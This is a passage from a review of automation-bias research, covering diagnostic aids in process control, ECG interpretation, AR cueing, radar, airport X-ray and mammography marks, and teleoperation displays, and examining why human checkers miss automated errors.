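In the second experiment, 88 new students, in four groups of 22, worked with the aid that carried out repairs. For two groups the aid gave five right diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and for the other two it gave 20. One group in each pair had also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings he or she had opened, and how those readings related to one another. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported the results for the same 88 students, so the two papers do not count as independent evidence.

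Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it had been much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although according to the log he had opened both. The last of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason for doing so.

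To catch an error, an operator must look at the raw data, notice that it conflicts with the annotation, and overrule the system. The error must also be visible in the data. The table below relates the counts above to these four steps, on the assumption that every error was visible and that everyone who caught the error had looked at enough of the data to do so.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
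|---|---|---|
| Students who met the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Looked at enough of the raw data | 35 of 42 (83%) | 82 of 88 (93%) |
| Noticed the conflict, having looked | not measured separately | 78 of 82 (95%) |
| Overruled the aid, having noticed | not measured separately | 77 of 78 (99%) |
| Noticed and overruled, having looked | 24 of 35 (69%) | 77 of 82 (94%) |
| Caught the error | 24 of 42 (57%) | 77 of 88 (88%) |

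In the first experiment, the larger loss came after the students had opened the readings. If all 42 had made complete checks, and had noticed the error and overruled the computer at the observed rate, the share who caught the error would have risen from 57% to 69%. If everyone who looked had done both, the share would have risen to 83%. In the second experiment, the two losses were about equal. Students who noticed the conflict nearly always acted on it, which suggests that persuading people to trust their own judgement over the computer's would have achieved little here. The result might be different in a workplace where overruling the system means stopping a production line or contradicting a superior.

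The evidence that people looked at the readings without taking them in comes from what four students remembered. A student might have seen a low flow, misinterpreted it, accepted the diagnosis and later "remembered" a normal reading because it fit the decision. General forgetfulness is less likely, since only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings. But those 77 had a reason to remember readings that had just proved the aid wrong, so they are not an ideal comparison. Tracking eye movements and asking about the readings before the decision would have given stronger evidence, though asking then might have drawn students' attention to the readings.

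### What experience of failure changes

All the aided students had been told that the aid could be wrong, so a warning is evidently not enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Seeing the aid fail did seem to reduce it. In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the critical wrong diagnosis (about 20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once (4.5%). Manzey and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but one more error in the experienced group would have made it non-significant by the conventional threshold.

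The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met a failure at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings afterwards, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their stated trust in the aid fell sharply and recovered slowly over the following correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Anyone monitoring them with trust questionnaires would have wrongly expected their checking to decline.

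Errors were not more common after a long run of correct diagnoses either. Among students with no experience of failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with 3 of 22 after 20. Manzey and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people should learn from each unnecessary check that checking is a waste of time. The groups were too small to rule this effect out, and two hours may be too short for it to appear.

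Earlier AutoCAMS experiments by Elin Bahner and her colleagues examined which kind of failure people need to experience. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes one from 2006 in which some students encountered wrong diagnoses during training while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often while the alarm was silent.

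Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment with 24 students, one of whom they excluded for ignoring the procedure. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. The experimenters then told these students which faults they had detected themselves, so nobody could overlook the misses. The other half saw the aid report all ten faults correctly. Both groups received the same warning. In the test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

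| | Experienced misses in training | Only heard that failures might occur |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, with no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Experiencing misses in training made students look at the raw data more when the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed. The other group did nearly as well on the second, presumably because they had by then experienced a miss themselves. But the training had no detectable effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost equal numbers from each group.

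Bahner and colleagues attribute this to people judging each function of an aid separately. The training gave students good reason to do so, because those who experienced misses learned that the aid could miss a fault, but every diagnosis they saw was right. Checking for misses also involves sampling gauges from time to time without a prompt, while checking a diagnosis involves comparing particular gauges with it, so practice at the first need not improve the second.

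With only 23 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on diagnosis checking. The mirror-image result from 2006 makes the explanation more convincing, although the finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that operators rely on. For the drone operator, that would mean practice flights on which the detector misses people, boxes rocks and mislabels a member of the search team.

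The errors in this experiment also had a different mix of causes. About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the relevant readings, compared with 7 of 18 and 6 of 11 in the later experiments. Those who followed it had opened only 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who caught it had opened 89%. When people habitually skip readings, as these students did, they miss most errors because they haven't checked for them. In the later experiments, students opened nearly all the readings, so a larger share of the missed errors came from students who had opened the relevant readings but still didn't notice the problem. Making readings easier to open should therefore help people who skip them more than people who already check everything.

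Across the three experiments, only about 46 students followed the critical wrong diagnosis, and all but two of them had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis before. The participants were engineering students with a few days' experience. Manzey and colleagues note that this kind of bias normally develops over months or years, and say they do not know how compressing that process into hours affected the strength of the bias. Professional operators know their plant much better than a student can after a day of training, but they may also have seen the automation give the right answer thousands of times.

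### Data that stay in view

AutoCAMS hides its readings until someone clicks, but displaying them permanently would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (1997), Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman superimposed the display that participants had to monitor on the display for their main task. Having both in front of them while they worked on the main task was not enough to restore monitoring. Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment as an early example of looking without seeing.

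Superimposing the display removes most of the effort of looking, since the operator no longer has to move their eyes or click. But the main task still competes for attention, and two displays can compete even when they are in the same place. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2007 flight-simulator study in which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes. Pilots looked at the indicator that showed which mode their flight-management system was in, but still made errors that suggested they had not registered it. The pilots were trained professionals using a display designed for the purpose, so the effect is not limited to students who click out of habit.

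The students in Skitka's study fit the same pattern. They always had accurate gauges on screen but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The study has no record of where they looked, so it is unclear whether they ignored the gauges, failed to take them in or disbelieved them.

### Physicians and the electrocardiogram

Physicians who read electrocardiograms (ECGs) provide a field case, since they have years of practice and can see the raw data. An ECG is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Most modern machines add a computer's interpretation, which a physician is supposed to check against the trace. One common finding is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Its signs are irregular beats and the absence of P waves, the small waves that normally precede each beat. The computer sometimes reports atrial fibrillation in patients who don't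 have it, because extra beats can also make a rhythm irregular and patient movement can hide or imitate P waves.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. They found that 442 of the interpretations (19%) were wrong, affecting 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the ordering physician did not correct the error. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the heart's rhythm and drugs to prevent clotting, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

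Physicians therefore caught the error for about three patients in four. Other studies found higher and lower rates. In *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs. Physicians had corrected 85% of the computer's false readings of atrial fibrillation. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covered 31 primary-care centres in southern Sweden and included atrial flutter, a related rhythm that calls for the same anti-clotting drugs. The computer was wrong for 89 of 988 patients. Of the 77 cases with the physician's own interpretation on record, physicians had accepted the error in 36 (47%) and corrected it in 41.

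The 36 cases may not all be automation bias. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the errors were hard to detect, and general practitioners can't be expected to read ECGs like specialists. In nine cases a physician consulted a cardiologist, who gave the right diagnosis every time. The evidence in the trace was therefore visible to a specialist, but not necessarily to the person who had to make the decision. Medical records also cannot show whether a physician who accepted the error had studied the trace, glanced at it or read only the computer's text.

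A randomized trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarize, gives a better idea of how much the computer itself contributes. Hospital residents interpreted ECGs with and without the computer's reading:

| | With the computer's reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs that the computer read correctly | 68% right | 53% right |
| ECGs that the computer read wrongly | 48% right | 57% right |

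When the computer's reading was wrong, the residents got 52% of the ECGs wrong, compared with the 43% they would have got wrong without it. Most of their errors on these ECGs therefore came from the difficulty of the traces. In AutoCAMS, most of the aided students' errors came from the aid, since 43% of them got the critical fault wrong, compared with 1 of the 14 students who worked by hand. The residents also got almost a third of the ECGs wrong when the computer's reading was right, so they were not simply copying it.

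Lindow and colleagues also describe a study by Hillson and colleagues with simulated cases, in which primary-care physicians did much worse. Two of the ECGs came with a wrong computer reading of the rhythm, and 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% corrected the other. The computer's readings shortened interpretation time by a quarter and improved diagnoses overall. We can't tell how much the wrong readings contributed to the physicians' errors without knowing how many would have read those two ECGs correctly on their own.

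The field studies also leave out correct readings that physicians rejected, because the researchers examined patient records only where the computer was wrong. In the Swedish clinics, about 91% of the computer's positive readings were correct. If physicians corrected 53% of the wrong ones and accepted all the right ones, their checking would have raised accuracy from 91% to about 96%. If they also rejected more than about 5% of the correct readings, it would have lowered accuracy overall. (This counts both errors equally, which a cardiologist would not do, since one can lead to an untreated stroke risk and the other to needless bleeding risk.)

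Physicians may also have less chance than the students did to learn from the computer's failures. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students discovered their mistake within about a minute. A physician who accepts a false reading of atrial fibrillation may never learn it was wrong, and Lindow and colleagues observe that such diagnoses tend to stay with patients. Twelve of the Swedish patients started taking anticoagulants because of the error, and five of them later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that manages these drugs. Lindow and colleagues suggest that skilled readers at this service recheck the ECG of each patient referred to it, because every Swedish patient who starts anticoagulants already goes through such a service.

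## How markings on an image change what operators find

ECG machines print their interpretation beside the trace, but many detectors mark the image itself, for example by drawing a box around a suspected tumour or bomb. The operator can then see the raw data without opening anything else. If the operator still misses an automation error, it is because of where they looked or how they judged what they saw.

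### How a mark changes a search

Searching a cluttered scene is slow because people have to examine many of the objects one at a time. Suppose n objects are not the target and each takes T seconds to reject. On average the searcher gets through half of them before reaching the target, so

search time = a + nT/2

where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A mark that is always right cuts this to about a + T. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, measured the saving with 24 people who wore an augmented-reality headset, which draws symbols over the wearer's view of the real world. They had to find one toy-brick object among 32 placed around a room. This took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.87 seconds with an arrow that always pointed to the target. By the formula, each object took about 0.36 seconds to reject, and confirming and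 selecting the target took about 4.5 seconds. The arrow removed nearly all of the searching, so most of the time left went on confirmation, which is the step that can catch a wrong mark.

When marks can be wrong, their effect on how observers treat the rest of the image matters too. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites eye-tracking work by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in which observers mainly inspected the marked areas. Looking at the mark first does no harm in itself, but an observer who then stops early leaves part of the image unexamined. The mark also tends to lower the observer's criterion for reporting a target inside the box and raise it elsewhere.

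An observer is therefore less likely to look at a target outside the box, and less likely to recognize it after looking. In an invented example, an observer viewing an unmarked image looks at 90% of targets and recognizes 84% of those, which corresponds to a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion. The observer then finds 76% of all targets. If a mark elsewhere in the image reduces the share looked at to 70%, the observer finds 59%. If the observer also raises the criterion by half a standard deviation, the share recognized falls to 69% of those looked at, and the observer finds 48% of all targets. An eye-tracker can help to separate the two effects, because a shorter search leaves targets that nobody fixated, while a higher criterion leaves targets that people fixated and dismissed. It can't distinguish a dismissed target from one that the observer looked at without seeing.

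### Unmarked targets that matter more

An unmarked target may be more dangerous to a soldier than a marked one. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues studied this problem in a series of experiments around 2000, partly for the US Army. They showed participants a virtual landscape in which symbols marked some of the hidden targets. The symbols appeared either over the scene in a head-mounted display or on a handheld screen that participants had to look down at.

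*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) describes an experiment in which 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while also doing a terrain-association task. The experimenters varied the cues, their reliability and the level of detail in the scenery, and half of the participants steered through the terrain themselves. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This narrowing, known as attentional tunnelling, depended on how reliable the cues were.

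Drawing symbols over the scene on a head-mounted display saves the wearer from looking down, but it covers part of the view. To study this trade-off, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001), in *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, and Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, varied how precisely the cue located the target and how cluttered the display was. In their summary of the series, Warden and colleagues report that head-mounted cues worked better than handheld ones in every experiment, but that the overlaid symbols made small unmarked targets harder to detect. They attribute this smaller drawback to clutter.

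Clutter and tunnelling call for different remedies. Smaller or fainter symbols should help if the problem is clutter, where the symbols hide the target. They may not help with tunnelling, where the symbols hold the observer's attention, because a tiny arrow could do as much harm as a large box. Yeh's finding about reliability suggests that attention is at least part of the explanation, because an unreliable symbol covers as much of the scene as a reliable one.

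*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which the cues were right 85% of the time. Soldiers did better with an arrow in the headset than with a handheld display when the cue was right, but worse when the cue pointed to something that was not a target. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) cites this experiment among the evidence that people follow wrong cues more readily when the cues are more realistic.

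"Realistic" can describe either the cue or the scenery. A cue that seems fixed to an object leaves no doubt about which object it marks, so the observer doesn't have to work that out and skips a step in which doubts might have arisen. Detailed scenery may make the whole display look more trustworthy without making the detector any better. A designer can't do much about the first effect without making the cue less useful, but the second depends mainly on presentation.

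### Why the best cue did the most harm

In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues compared three kinds of cue with each other and with unaided search. Fifty-six psychology students sat facing 48 toy-brick objects spread around half a room. Before each trial, they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched with an arrow that pointed to the target, a minimap that showed its position from above, a picture of the target that stayed in view, or no cue. They answered by looking at an object and pressing a button.

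For half of the students, the cue was always right. For the other 28, it was wrong on two of the 12 trials with each cue. On those trials the target was not in the room, and the cue indicated a similar object that differed from it in two ways, such as colour and shape. Students were then supposed to select a blue practice object to answer "not present". The experimenters warned this group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, but gave no feedback during the test.

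| | Arrow | Picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Right answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Average time for those who followed a wrong cue | 11 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average time for those who rejected a wrong cue | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |

The paper once gives 57% instead of 43% for the picture, but 57% appears to be the share of errors. A wrong minimap produced almost the same results as a wrong arrow. The percentages for wrong cues come from few trials. With 28 students and two wrong cues each, 13% is about seven right answers out of 56. The gap between the arrow and the picture is still far too large to be chance.

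Warden and colleagues conclude that the more effective a cue is when it is right, the more readily people follow it when it is wrong. They call this the "lumberjack" principle, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The principle fits the results well, but the experiment also suggests two more specific causes.

One explanation is memory. Students with the picture could compare it directly with the object in front of them. Those with the arrow or the minimap could see the object perfectly well, but had to compare it from memory with a picture that had disappeared ten seconds or more before.

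The other is the time it takes to reject the cue. A student who doubted the arrow had to examine the other 47 objects before concluding that the target was absent. At Warden and colleagues' estimate of about 0.4 seconds per object, that takes 19 seconds. In practice, students who rejected a wrong arrow took half a minute longer than those who followed it. With the picture, the difference was only about 15 seconds, because students had to search the room anyway. An experiment that showed the arrow and the picture together would remove the memory problem but not the need to search, so it could show how much each contributes.

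It is also hard to say how many of the errors the cues caused. Warden and colleagues use the error rate without cues, roughly 30%, to estimate how often students would have erred on their own. They attribute about half of the errors with a wrong picture, and most of those with a wrong arrow or minimap, to blindly following the cue. But the target was present in most of the trials without cues. Searching may be harder when the target is absent and the room contains a close lookalike, in which case the estimate attributes too many errors to the cues.

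An aid can raise overall accuracy while making its own errors harder to catch. Compared with unaided work,

net change in accuracy = (share of right cues × gain when right) − (share of wrong cues × loss when wrong)

Students without a cue were right on 65% of trials. A correct arrow raised that by 24 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 52. Because five in six cues were correct, the arrow raised accuracy by about 11 points overall, to 76%. This was slightly better than the picture's 74%, even though the arrow did the most harm when wrong. If these accuracies stayed the same at other error rates, the picture would give higher overall accuracy than the arrow once more than about 23% of the cues were wrong, and the arrow would be worse than no cue above about 32%. The accuracies would probably change, though, since people tend to check more when they know that a system is unreliable.

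The 76% is also lower than the 83% a student would have scored by always selecting what the arrow indicated. As in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots, people who could see the evidence did worse than the aid alone.

In Warden's experiment, the researchers planted the errors. In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) used an actual machine-learning detector, YOLOv5, to cue objects in a headset. Fifty-three participants worked with cues that were right either 100% or 88.9% of the time, and the researchers compared both groups with a condition without cues. Cues could speed up the search and improve performance, but participants with imperfect cues did much worse than those with perfect ones and often followed the wrong cues. The students' mistakes in Warden's experiment are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to hand-picked lookalikes.

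### Boxes on radar images

Military researchers had earlier tested marks on images that were much harder to read. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) used aerial radar images in which vehicles appear as a few bright spots. Every image contained a missile launcher, which was the target, and two trucks, one of them chosen because it resembled the launcher. Twelve observers looked for the launcher in 180 images without marks and in the same 180 with four boxes each. In a third of the marked images, all four boxes were on empty ground or vegetation. Observers could switch the boxes off and choose any point in the image.

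Overall, observers found the launcher in 79% of images with or without the boxes, and took about 5.5 seconds either way. But their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes. On the most cluttered ground, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

The average conceals large differences between images:

| Launcher found | Open ground | Edge of a wood | Scattered trees | All sites |
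|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Boxes on no vehicles | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on launcher and similar truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues conclude that four false boxes are worse than no help at all, because 71% is significantly lower than 79%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 79% covers all 180 images, while the 71% covers only the 60 in which the algorithm's four strongest candidates included no vehicle. A vehicle too faint for the algorithm may also have been too faint for the observers, with or without boxes. Observers who ignored the boxes completely would still have scored 79% overall in both conditions, with lower scores on the hard images and higher scores on the easy ones, which is much the same pattern as in the table. Comparing scores for the same 60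 images with and without boxes would show whether the false boxes made detection worse.

The open-ground column also shows that false boxes don't always mislead observers. Where the launcher stood out clearly, observers found it every time, even with all four boxes in the wrong place. They did worst on open ground when all three vehicles had boxes, perhaps because the boxes made the trucks seem more likely to be the launcher, although this too could reflect differences between the images.

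See and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which the benefit of marks depended on how many were false. In a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues, operators picked out the right target with a probability of 0.67 without marks. With marks, the probability was 0.93 when none were false, 0.90 with one false mark per image, and 0.67 with three. Each false mark takes time and attention even if the operator correctly rejects it, so a detector that marks every target can still fail to help operators if it also makes too many false marks.

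### Airport screeners and the knife outside the frame

Most of these experiments tested beginners at the task, but Huegli and colleagues tested professional airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of cabin bags. At some airports, an explosives detector puts a red frame around anything in the image that might be a bomb. It does not detect guns or knives, so screeners must find those themselves. If it frames a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife, the result is a miscue.

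The researchers analysed data from 99 screeners, who each judged 534 bags and had up to 15 seconds per bag. The bags included 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. In all three groups of screeners, the simulated detector framed 48 of the bombs and made 32 false alarms. The groups differed only in where the false alarms occurred. One group had them all in harmless bags, another had them all in bags with a gun or a knife, and the third had half in each kind.

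Screeners in the two groups with miscues had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose false alarms were all in harmless bags. For guns, which are larger and easier to recognize, the group with only miscues showed no clear loss, but the mixed group found fewer.

The average loss of eight points may understate a miscue's effect on detection in a single image. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had a red frame in the wrong place. If detection suffered only in those images, it fell by about 16 points there. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had a miscue, so the same reasoning gives about 32 points. That seems implausibly large, so miscues may also have affected how screeners searched other bags, or chance differences between the groups may have contributed.

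The miscue group's result is also odd because every false alarm in that group was in a bag with a gun or a knife. A screener who saw that the frame was wrong therefore had conclusive evidence of a weapon elsewhere in the image. The screeners could have learned this from their 66 practice trials with feedback, but they still found fewer knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to end their search early. They found no difference in response times between the groups, which offers little support for that idea, although screeners could have spent time on the frame instead of the rest of the bag. They had no eye-tracking data and recommend collecting some.

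Huegli and colleagues also point out that the screeners rejected most wrong frames, especially in the group with only miscues, and they interpret this as evidence against complacency. However, they counted a screener as following the detector only if he or she clicked on the framed spot. In a bag with a gun, a screener would naturally click on the gun. The low rate of following wrong frames may therefore reflect the presence of a better target as much as closer inspection of the frame.

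The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, while the detector alone marked 75%. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the bombs that the detector missed. This is good evidence that skilled people who can see the raw image still search the unmarked parts of it. The screeners knew the detector's hit rate, and any bag might contain a bomb, so they had good reason to look. No group worked without the detector, so we don't know whether the screeners would have found more of the missed bombs on their own.

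Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second inspection, where staff test it for traces of explosives or open it. The screener would still search the X-ray image but would no longer decide whether the frame is right. At the experiment's 7% false-alarm rate, about one harmless bag in 14 would need the second inspection. A bag with a miscue would also get a second search, even if the first screener missed the knife.

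### Mammography

In the late 1990s, radiologists began screening for breast cancer with early computer-aided detection programs, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced such a program. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies increased by about a fifth, and the share of cancers found did not clearly increase. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) studied later digital images, on which radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection and 87.3% without it.

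The low base rate of cancer explains much of this disappointment. Screening typically finds about five cancers per thousand women, so a program that puts one false mark on each examination produces about 200 false marks for every cancer. Radiologists who dismiss so many marks may also dismiss some correct ones. Huegli and colleagues cite studies by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004 and Kunar and colleagues in 2017 in which marks on the cancer helped readers more than marks elsewhere in the image.

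Today's programs are far more accurate than earlier ones, but their errors still influence radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, and 12 were wrong.

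| Correct ratings | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the system's suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong BI-RADS rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The system probably didn't cause some of these errors, because neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart and radiologists often disagree about them. The wrong suggestions were labels for the whole examination, so the radiologists had more trouble judging what they saw than knowing where to look.

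Radiologists working with AI have done well in actual screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious findings. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cut the number of readings by 44%. In follow-up results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cancers found between screenings, including those that screening had missed, numbered 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was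 not worse.

Dratsch and colleagues' results are compatible with those of the MASAI trial, because a program that is right about nearly every woman can improve screening even if radiologists catch few of its errors. MASAI changed several things at once, including how many people read each mammogram, so it can't show how much the marks contributed or what radiologists did when a mark was wrong. The trial is the better evidence for a health service deciding whether to buy the system, but it offers little help in judging whether the radiologist is an effective safeguard against the system's mistakes.

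### Where the eyes go when the highlight is wrong

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeldt (2023), in *The Benefits and Costs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Visual Quality Control*, recorded participants' eye movements, which the screening study did not. In two experiments, participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds and decided whether any of the bars were faulty. They always knew whether the AI had classified a mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment they also saw highlights on the areas behind that classification. This isolates the effect of the highlights from that of the classification itself.

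Highlights made participants faster. They reduced errors when they marked the fault, but increased errors when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. In that case, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. So at least part of the harm from a misplaced highlight arises because people never look at the fault, and a clearer picture of it would not have helped them. Participants differed widely, however, and some still searched the whole mould.

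Designers often add highlights so that people can check the AI's reasoning, but this experiment suggests that highlights can also mislead people. When the AI correctly reported a fault in the mould but highlighted an intact bar, participants could see that its reasoning was wrong. They could also easily conclude from the intact bar that the whole mould was fine.

### Which errors cost the most

Misplaced marks have been the most consistently harmful. They affected students, screeners and readers of mammograms, and Müller's eye-movement data provide a mechanism. The size of the effect varies between studies. In a 2005 baggage experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues describe, students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. The loss was much smaller for the screeners, who were professionals and had colour images, which make weapons easier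 to see. Their detector also searched for bombs rather than knives. A student may stop looking for a knife once a knife detector has framed a harmless object, but a bomb detector's frame gives a screener no reason to stop. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced marks to do more harm at real checkpoints, where prohibited items are much rarer than in their experiment, in which almost a quarter of the bags contained one.

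The studies disagreed most about false alarms. Students followed a wrong arrow on most trials, but screeners whose detector put 32 false frames on harmless bags did not wrongly report significantly more of those bags than screeners who saw none on them. Expertise may explain some of this difference, and so may the marked objects. Warden and colleagues chose lookalikes that differed from the target in two details, and the students had to remember what the target looked like. A trained screener knows that a bomb needs a detonator, a power source and wires, and can check whether they are in the frame.

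Whether operators miss an unmarked target seems to depend mainly on whether they are still looking for it. The screeners were still looking for bombs and found most of the unmarked ones. Yeh's participants were not expecting the more important targets, and cues drew attention away from those targets. Warden tried to reproduce this effect in three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. Participants searched for a routine target, which a cue sometimes marked, and for a less expected, higher-priority target, which never had a cue. They clearly tended to follow wrong cues, but showed only a trend towards missing the priority target. The effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested, or it may weaken when people know that a second kind of target exists. People who have been told to expect a target can't be surprised by it,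 so experiments with many trials per person are poorly suited to measuring how often operators miss something truly unexpected.

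## Evidence from remote robots, drones and vehicles

The screeners and radiologists had a complete picture that stayed still while they examined it. In teleoperation, where a person controls or assists a machine from a distance through its sensors, the picture may be incomplete and out of date. The operator can't walk around an object to see behind it, or look up to check whether the machine has moved.

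### Old pictures and current drawings

Video needs so much bandwidth that the video from a robot can stop updating while other data still arrive. The organizers of the DARPA Robotics Challenge created this problem on purpose. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the competition after the Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage work on robots for disaster sites. At the Finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators sat in separate control rooms, and the organizers degraded the radio link for the indoor tasks.

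Boston Engineering (2022), which led a study of the operators, reports that one slow line of 9,600 baud, or roughly 9,600 bits a second, stayed open throughout. Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints. If each joint angle takes 16 bits, such a line can carry about 20 complete sets of angles a second, while a compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes takes about 42 seconds. (These sizes are only examples, and real messages also carry timing and error checks.)

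Most teams therefore drew an avatar, a three-dimensional model of the robot posed from its joint angles, inside a point cloud, the set of surface points measured by a laser scanner, or lidar. The avatar could keep moving while the surroundings on the screen were long out of date. Some teams displayed a second avatar where the robot had been when the last image or scan arrived, so that operators could see how far it had moved since. In a complete blackout, the avatar could only follow the commands the operator had sent, whether or not the robot had carried them out.

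A gap in a point cloud may be free space or an unseen obstacle, because the cloud is empty both where the laser met nothing and where it could not reach. In *Shared Autonomy*, James describes other weaknesses from the operator's point of view at the Trials, the competition round held in December 2013. The scans became sparse away from the lidar's axis. The software added up scans over time, so anything that had moved left a blur, and operators often had to collect a fresh cloud and freeze it before they reached for an object.

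The robot also thinned out and compressed its data before sending them, so, as James points out, it might find objects in its dense scan that the operator could not see. In the experiments with gauges and X-ray images, the person had at least as much evidence as the aid. A remote operator may have less, and can therefore be wrong to overrule the robot because the screen looks empty.

### Twenty teams at the Robotics Challenge

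All 23 teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals designed their own controls and displays, and 20 let researchers into their control rooms. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) recorded how often each team attempted a task, how long it took and how many critical incidents occurred. They related these measures to the robot, the operators' strategies, the method of control and the amount of sensor fusion.

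Sensor fusion here means showing several kinds of data in a shared frame of reference, for example a camera image, a point cloud and the avatar in a scene that the operator can rotate. Norton and colleagues concluded that several fused displays with adjustable viewpoints improved performance, in combination with other features such as a good division of work between operator and robot.

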